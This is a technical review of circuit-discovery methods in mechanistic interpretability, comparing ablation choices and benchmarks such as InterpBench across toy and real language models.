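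The replacement value also affected the knockout results. On IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the whole model with donor activations did less damage than knocking out only the circuit. This anomaly disappeared with zeros. It may arise because a model with donor activations everywhere processes a single coherent prompt, whereas a partial knockout mixes two. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage alone can't establish a circuit's quality, especially with donor activations.

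Removing the least important half or so of the edges in the published Greater-Than circuit, or the least important fifth in the published IOI circuit, had little effect on faithfulness. Many different circuits therefore score about the same as the published ones.

### Many circuits that all pass

A very small network has few enough circuits to test them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network deleted, which is close to zero ablation. They found 85 different circuits that gave the right answer every time.

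The 85 circuits may represent fewer than 85 rival mechanisms. They differ in size, and some presumably contain others, since adding a harmless edge to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. XOR is also an easy test, with only four combinations of inputs apart from some added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, they found fewer valid explanations. Even so, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one candidate. In a larger model, more than one circuit could likewise have a *Q* of 100%.

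*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a later series of posts on choosing between circuits in such networks, reports that counterfactual comparisons distinguish the candidate circuits better than outputs or interventions alone, though the conclusions depend on the causal framework used.

Méloux and colleagues also tried interchange interventions, the kind of swap that SIIT uses for training. They took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for ways to place each one in the network so that swapping activations had exactly the effects the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms had such placements, 159 in total. An interchange intervention accuracy of 100% therefore doesn't by itself show that a network runs one particular algorithm.

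InterpBench's labels have somewhat more support than that, because Gupta and colleagues chose the circuit's placement before training, instead of searching a finished network for a match, and added the strictness loss. Méloux and colleagues recommend this kind of requirement, that an explanation should give causal grounds for whatever it leaves out. Meeting the requirement narrows the possibilities but doesn't prove that no other algorithm would pass the same swaps in the same network.

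## How far results from artificial models carry over

The benchmark models are tiny networks with one algorithmic task each, while a language model is large and trained to predict all kinds of text. The benchmark models' weights may also be compiled instead of learned by gradient descent. Gupta and colleagues designed SIIT to remove this second difference, and their evidence of realism concerns only that difference.

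### What is artificial, and which results it weakens

Most weights in a Tracr model are zero, and its idle heads and MLPs output exactly zero. Overwriting an idle component with zeros, a mean or a donor's value therefore changes nothing, so Tracr models can't show how much harm a replacement does just by being unusual. ACDC's perfect recovery with zeros on two Tracr programs is no evidence that zeros are safe elsewhere. The X-Proportion result doesn't have this weakness, because one clear case is enough to establish that an edge can be necessary under zeros and unnecessary under resampling.

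Tracr also gives every variable its own dimensions. Many researchers think trained networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so that features have to overlap, which is called superposition. In an invented example, features A, B and C share two dimensions and point 120 degrees apart. A circuit component reads A by measuring how far the residual stream points in A's direction. The circuit writes A with strength 1, but a head outside the circuit writes B with strength 1. B points partly opposite to A, so the reading is only 0.5.

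Suppose the outside head writes B on one prompt in ten and otherwise writes nothing. On a prompt where it writes B, zeroing the head raises the circuit's reading from 0.5 to 1, replacing its output with the mean gives 0.95, and using a random donor gives 1 nine times out of ten. Ablating the head can therefore double the reading even though the head carries no information about A. In a Tracr model the reading would be 1 with or without ablation. A single overlap may have little effect, but a faithfulness test replaces the whole complement, which changes the interference from many features at once. InterpBench doesn't help here, because each of its models performs one task and, as Gupta and colleagues say, has too few features to show superposition.

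Because each InterpBench model performs only one task, it also can't be used to test whether a circuit is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports experiments on six tasks in five language models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers built each task's circuit from the heads and MLPs that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG as the ranking method, zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than zeroing another task's circuit did. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 were MLPs. A good score on InterpBench therefore shows that a method can distinguish the parts a model uses from those it doesn't, which is probably easier than distinguishing the parts used for one task from those used for every task.

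The assumption that there is a single correct circuit seems more plausible in small models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a copying task in which the model sees a string of unrelated words, later sees the start of the string again, and has to supply the next word. The researchers used ACDC to find circuits in five Pythia models, repeating each search three times with fresh prompts. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, 68% to 73% of the edges appeared in all three searches. In the largest, with 1.4 billion, only 21% to 27% did. But circuits from one search were about as accurate on another search's prompts as on their own, with ratios between 0.990 and 1.017. If a benchmark used one of these circuits as the ground truth, it would count many edges in the other two as errors. AUROC against a fixed list of edges may therefore be less meaningful for larger models.

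The benchmark's algorithms are also unusually tidy, because people or GPT-4 wrote them as programs. Each step fits inside a head or an MLP and works the same way on every input. In the language models that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers, a task seems to rely on roughly the same components from prompt to prompt, but not the same neurons. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the top-ranked components on a prompt, but only 3.9% of the top-ranked neurons. Noise in the rankings could explain some of the difference. If the rest is real, the neurons that matter change with the prompt, and results from models with one fixed circuit per task don't show which ablation works best for that kind of mechanism.

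Resampling rarely misranks InterpBench circuits, but SIIT's strictness loss makes this weaker evidence that resampling would work as well on language models. The loss trained the InterpBench models so that resampling nodes outside the circuit has little effect on the output, and no language model has been trained this way.

### The same test on GPT-2

Swapping one node at a time separates the circuit from the rest of the model almost perfectly in InterpBench, but in GPT-2 small the effects of the two groups overlap. Gupta and colleagues found that half of the heads in the hand-found IOI circuit had an effect of 1.4% or less, while the median effect of heads outside the circuit was 0.8%.

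Part of that 0.8% may not be an effect of swapping, because the published score counts every output that differs from the correct answer, including those on prompts that the intact model already gets wrong. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' prompts. Components outside the circuit had a lower quartile of 0.7% and a median and upper quartile of 0.8%, which looks like a baseline error rate. If the error rate on the new prompts was similar, swapping most outside components had almost no effect, and swapping a typical circuit head changed under 1% of answers. The overlap would remain, though. The outside scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which is too large for values that are mostly so close together, so a few outside components must have much larger effects.

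Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out than the circuits in their models, or contain more redundancy. Either would make results more sensitive to the choice of ablation. Most InterpBench models have at least one node so important that swapping its activation always changes the output, which makes the circuit easy to detect. In GPT-2, a method has to add up many weak effects, and the total depends on which other components it ablates at the same time. The total also depends on the score used, since a logit difference registers changes too small to alter the answer.

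### How natural are the trained weights?

To measure realism, Gupta and colleagues compared their models with what they call natural ones, which are transformers that learned the same task by ordinary supervised training. They used two measures:

- **Weights:** They drew a histogram of the weights in one matrix, the output matrix of the first MLP in X-Proportion, and calculated its KL divergence from the natural model's histogram.
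- **Behaviour under ablation:** They ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced the nodes it rejected with their means, and recorded the model's accuracy at each threshold. They then correlated these accuracies with the natural model's. The figures below are averages over five tasks.

| Model | Divergence of weights from the natural model (0 is identical) | Correlation of accuracy with the natural model |
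|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Plain IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The IIT and SIIT models are both much closer to the natural model than the Tracr model is. The IIT model is slightly closer than the SIIT model, and Gupta and colleagues think this is probably because IIT doesn't restrict the nodes outside the circuit. If so, the strictness loss makes the circuit cleaner but the model a little less natural. However, they warn that the differences between SIIT and IIT are too small to support any substantial claim.

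The histogram is a weak test of realism. It counts how many weights have each value but ignores where they are in the matrix, so randomly shuffling a natural model's weights would give a divergence of 0, even though the shuffled network would compute nothing useful. Gradient descent from similar starting weights probably also gives similar histograms, regardless of what else the training does. The test does show that SIIT models lack Tracr's large number of zeros, which was one of the original complaints about Tracr.

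Accuracy under ablation is more relevant, but the correlation of 0.80 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two natural models agree with each other. If two natural models trained from different random starts also correlated at 0.80, SIIT models would look fully natural, but they would not if the natural models correlated at 0.99. Even unrelated models might correlate to some extent, because accuracy tends to fall in all of them as ACDC removes more of the model.

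These comparisons also didn't use the benchmark's own models. To keep the number of edges equal, Gupta and colleagues trained SIIT and natural models with the same architecture as the Tracr model, and matched each node to its counterpart. The published InterpBench models have extra heads that training had to make inactive, and an unnatural result seems most likely in those heads. Unlike language models, the "natural" models here are as small as the others and do only one task, so the figures don't measure the second gap.

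### Attempts at more realistic benchmarks

Lindner and colleagues made an early attempt to add some of the overlap that Tracr models lack, by compressing a sorting model so that its variables share dimensions. Gupta and colleagues object that compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, so components that did nothing before still do nothing afterwards.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso aimed to create polysemantic benchmarks, in which one component takes part in several unrelated computations. This would directly address the problem of having one task per model. InterpBench uses their changes to the training procedure, but each of its models still contains a single circuit. Gupta and colleagues leave models with several circuits to future work. They also propose training circuits into subspaces (selected directions within a component's activations), which would allow two computations to share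 a head.

Another approach is to design the task but train the model normally. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* does this in a control experiment, where a cue indicates which of two rules a small transformer should follow. Under one rule, the model copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. Under the other, it ignores the prompt and answers from a memorised table. The researchers first ablated groups of components directly and confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups in six trained models. They then ran their usual search, which found different circuits for the two rules.

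Models like these are more natural than SIIT models, because their training loss didn't specify where to implement each rule. But the researchers knew much less about them in advance. They had no list of true edges and knew only that two mechanisms were largely separate, which they had learned from an ablation experiment. This control can show that a search method detects a large difference in mechanism, but it can't be used to compute an AUROC or determine which replacement value is best.

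### Does failing here mean failing on large models?

Gupta and colleagues accept that good results on models as small as InterpBench's may not carry over to larger ones. But they argue that a method that can't recover an accurate circuit in InterpBench won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. They call this a worst-case analysis.

The argument holds only if InterpBench is easier than a language model in every respect that affects the method. It is easier in many respects, since its models have far fewer edges, its tasks are simple, and training has suppressed most of the interference from outside the circuit. But it may be harder in others. The unusually small gradients in SIIT models could cause a method that works well on ordinary gradients to fail. Exact edge patching did worse than a random ranking on MIB's known circuit but had the best faithfulness scores on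 GPT-2, although a sign error could explain the discrepancy. InterpBench also penalises searches that ablate with zeros for finding constants outside the circuit.

Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activations down into many separate features, are another exception. Gupta and colleagues did not evaluate them because the models are so small and have so few features that the results would be hard to interpret. That is sensible, but it implies that a method designed for large models could fail on small ones for reasons that don't apply to large ones.

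Even between the two artificial families, circuits aren't always easier to find in the simpler models. ACDC recovered nodes at least as well from the Tracr models as from the SIIT models on almost every task, which fits the assumption that realism makes circuits harder to find. But it recovered edges better from the SIIT models in five cases.

The claim also relies on an inference from accuracy in InterpBench (whether a circuit has the right edges) to faithfulness in language models (whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour). The MIB results give some reason to think that a method can do well on one measure without doing well on the other. A method's failure to recover the true edges of a small model is therefore at most indirect evidence that its circuits for a large model will reproduce that model's behaviour badly.

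A failure is more informative when its cause is known, and an AUROC alone doesn't identify the cause. If zeroing damages an InterpBench model because later components rely on a constant, it should cause similar damage in any language model whose components rely on constants. If a search fails because SIIT pushed the model's answers to near certainty, the failure may be specific to SIIT.

It is also risky to generalise from comparisons between methods. On InterpBench, ACDC and EAP-IG did not differ significantly in a test on 16 models. On the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, ACDC was far better than EAP-IG at the same circuit size. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for IOI in GPT-2 small, using its CircuitKIT software.

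| Model and task | Measure | ACDC | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, copying | Accuracy of the circuit | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 1.4B, copying | Accuracy of the circuit | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Faithfulness with counterfactual activations | 0.21 | 1.00 |

The procedures probably explain much of the reversal. EAP-IG scores each edge separately, so a small selection of edges can consist of disconnected pieces that pass nothing to the output. On IOI, Seth and colleagues required circuits with a fixed number of nodes, whereas ACDC normally returns however many edges pass its threshold. They attribute ACDC's low score to converting its output to a fixed size, not to its search. A tie on InterpBench would give no reason to expect either result.

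### Changing the ablation on trained models

Several recent studies varied the replacement value in models that were not trained to contain a particular circuit. Because the true circuit in these models is unknown, the studies can show how much a finding depends on the ablation, but not which ablation gives the correct finding.

The copying experiments provide the most detailed comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and searched for a circuit in each band and in a mixed control set. It then took the edges common to all five circuits, added the edges found only in one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy. If those extra edges did something special for that band, they should help much more on that band's words than on the others.

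| Model | Resampling: own band | Other bands | Means: own band | Other bands | Zeros: own band | Other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.099 | −0.115 | −0.127 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.401 | 0.386 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.361 | 0.293 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.427 | 0.358 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

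With resample ablation, the edges helped slightly more on their own band in every model, and the advantage was statistically significant. It was not significant with mean ablation and almost vanished with zero ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* therefore attributes the advantage to resampling rather than to real specialisation.

The table supports that explanation less well than it first appears to. Ablating with zeros reduces the three larger models to near chance, so the extra edges have almost no effect on any band and there is nothing to compare. Only the 160M model still gains from the extra edges under zeros, and in that model the advantage does disappear. With means, the estimated advantage in the three larger models is bigger than with resampling, at 0.048 to 0.069 compared with 0.016 to 0.028. It isn't significant because the measurements are noisier, but that doesn't show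 it is absent. The common core also stops working under means in those models, so the gains start from an accuracy close to zero.

The extra edges help on all bands under both resampling and mean ablation. But in the largest model, the gain on other bands is 97% of the gain on the edges' own band under resampling, and only 66% under mean ablation. A researcher who had used only mean ablation might have described these circuits as partly specialised.

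Keeping whole nodes can hide which edges matter in these larger models, as it can in the Tracr models. Keeping only the edges in the common core gave accuracies from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. Keeping every outgoing edge of the same nodes raised the range to between 0.51 and 0.99. In the largest model, the difference was 0.85, which is more than the effect of most changes of replacement value.

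### When the ablation makes little difference

The main findings in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* barely changed when the researchers replaced activations with their means instead of zeros, averaging over counterfactual prompts separately at each token position. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLPs. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. Circuits of heads and MLPs remained unspecific to their tasks, with the EAP-IG difference rising only from 0.7 to 1.6 points, and neuron circuits remained specific.

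This is reassuring about those findings but provides little evidence about faithfulness tests. The experiment ablates only the circuit, so the model keeps most of its components, whereas a faithfulness test replaces most of them. The experiment also used the same circuits throughout, so it doesn't show whether searching with a different replacement would have found the same parts.

Some of the agreement between ablation methods may reflect how destructive the ablations are. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLPs, and on the addition task the top-ranked 10% of its components includes nearly 24 of them on an average prompt. Removing almost every MLP would probably ruin the model's answers regardless of what replaced their outputs. Agreement on smaller interventions would be more informative. For neuron circuits, which cover a much smaller fraction of the model, results differed somewhat more between ablation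 methods. In the two Llama models, RelP's neuron circuits looked less necessary under mean ablation, with scores of 0.39 and 0.36, compared with 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation.

### High faithfulness with unfamiliar components

Seth and colleagues tested six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, replacing everything outside the circuit with counterfactual activations in some tests and zeros in others. They also counted how many of each method's 15 top-ranked components were among 15 heads from the circuit found by hand. EAP-GP is a version of EAP that adapts the path along which it takes gradients. IBCircuit learns a mask over components, and CD-T splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows them through the model.

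| Search method | Faithfulness, counterfactual | Faithfulness, zeros | Familiar heads in the top 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.000 | 0.698 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0 |

EAP-GP finds the most heads from the circuit in the literature. It scores perfectly when the rest of the model is replaced with counterfactual activations, but has one of the lowest scores when the rest is set to zero. CD-T has the best score with zero ablation, though none of its top 15 heads are in the literature's circuit. Seth and colleagues present CD-T's circuit as different from that one but equally faithful.

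That may overstate the difference. CD-T's top 15 components include all 12 of the model's MLPs, and the comparison list contains only heads, so at most three could have matched. The tested circuit is also larger than the top 15. At the same setting, circuits in a Llama and a Qwen model contain about 70% of the model's nodes, which in GPT-2 small would be around 109 of 156. (A sample printout for GPT-2 gives a circuit size of 46, so the figure is uncertain.) A circuit of either size could include many familiar heads ranked below the top 15. The result shows that two methods can disagree about which components are most important and still produce circuits that pass, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 can do the task without the heads Wang and colleagues identified.

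Results also differ between replacements in models other than GPT-2. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI and for completing years in models from six families. All 12 circuits scored at least 0.91 when the rest of the model was given counterfactual activations. When it was set to zero, scores ranged from 0.24 for IOI in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 for IOI in Phi-2. The most extreme case was a circuit for refusing harmful requests in a Qwen model. It recovered 85% of the model's preference for refusing when the rest of the model had activations from a harmless request, but its output favoured complying when the rest was set to zero.

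This pattern is expected if the rest of the model supplies constants to the circuit, as it seems to in some InterpBench models. Abnormal activations could equally well cause it, and these scores can't show which explanation is right.

Setting parts of a model to zero is the relevant intervention for some purposes, regardless of how it affects the activations. For example, pruning a model to make it smaller sets the removed parts to zero. When Seth and colleagues pruned 30% of a Llama model using ten rankings, the rankings with higher counterfactual faithfulness tended to preserve less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. When they stored some weights at lower precision, faithfulness under zero ablation predicted the remaining accuracy (0.73), but counterfactual faithfulness did not (0.23). The pruning result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, so it is only weak evidence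 that the best ablation for explaining a model may differ from the best one for compressing it.

### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models trained with most of their weights set to zero to make their circuits small and readable. The original experiments replaced pruned activations with mean values. In a replication on small models, replacing them with zeros usually gave much smaller circuits for the same task performance, so the researcher adopted zeros, but later found signs that the circuits misrepresented the models.

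One task was to choose between "him" and "her" for the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning data contained only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. One full model also gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 when both names had the same gender, which requires using the first name. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs on that model produced circuits that gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on such sentences, so those circuits used a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on.

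The method also built a circuit for a nonsensical task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, while a sensible pronoun task took about 10. The search can therefore assemble behaviour from parts that don't produce it in the intact model, and a good score on the task doesn't rule this out.

Normalisation layers rescale activations to a standard size, so they may amplify a circuit's weak contribution to the right answer once pruning has removed everything else. Fixing the scaling at its original values made the circuits larger, but improved performance on same-gender sentences in only one of two models. The Tracr-based InterpBench models lack these layers, so they can't be used to test for this amplification.

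The replication doesn't show that zero ablation caused the bad circuits, because it didn't repeat these checks with mean ablation. The researcher suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits, but that they would have needed around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.
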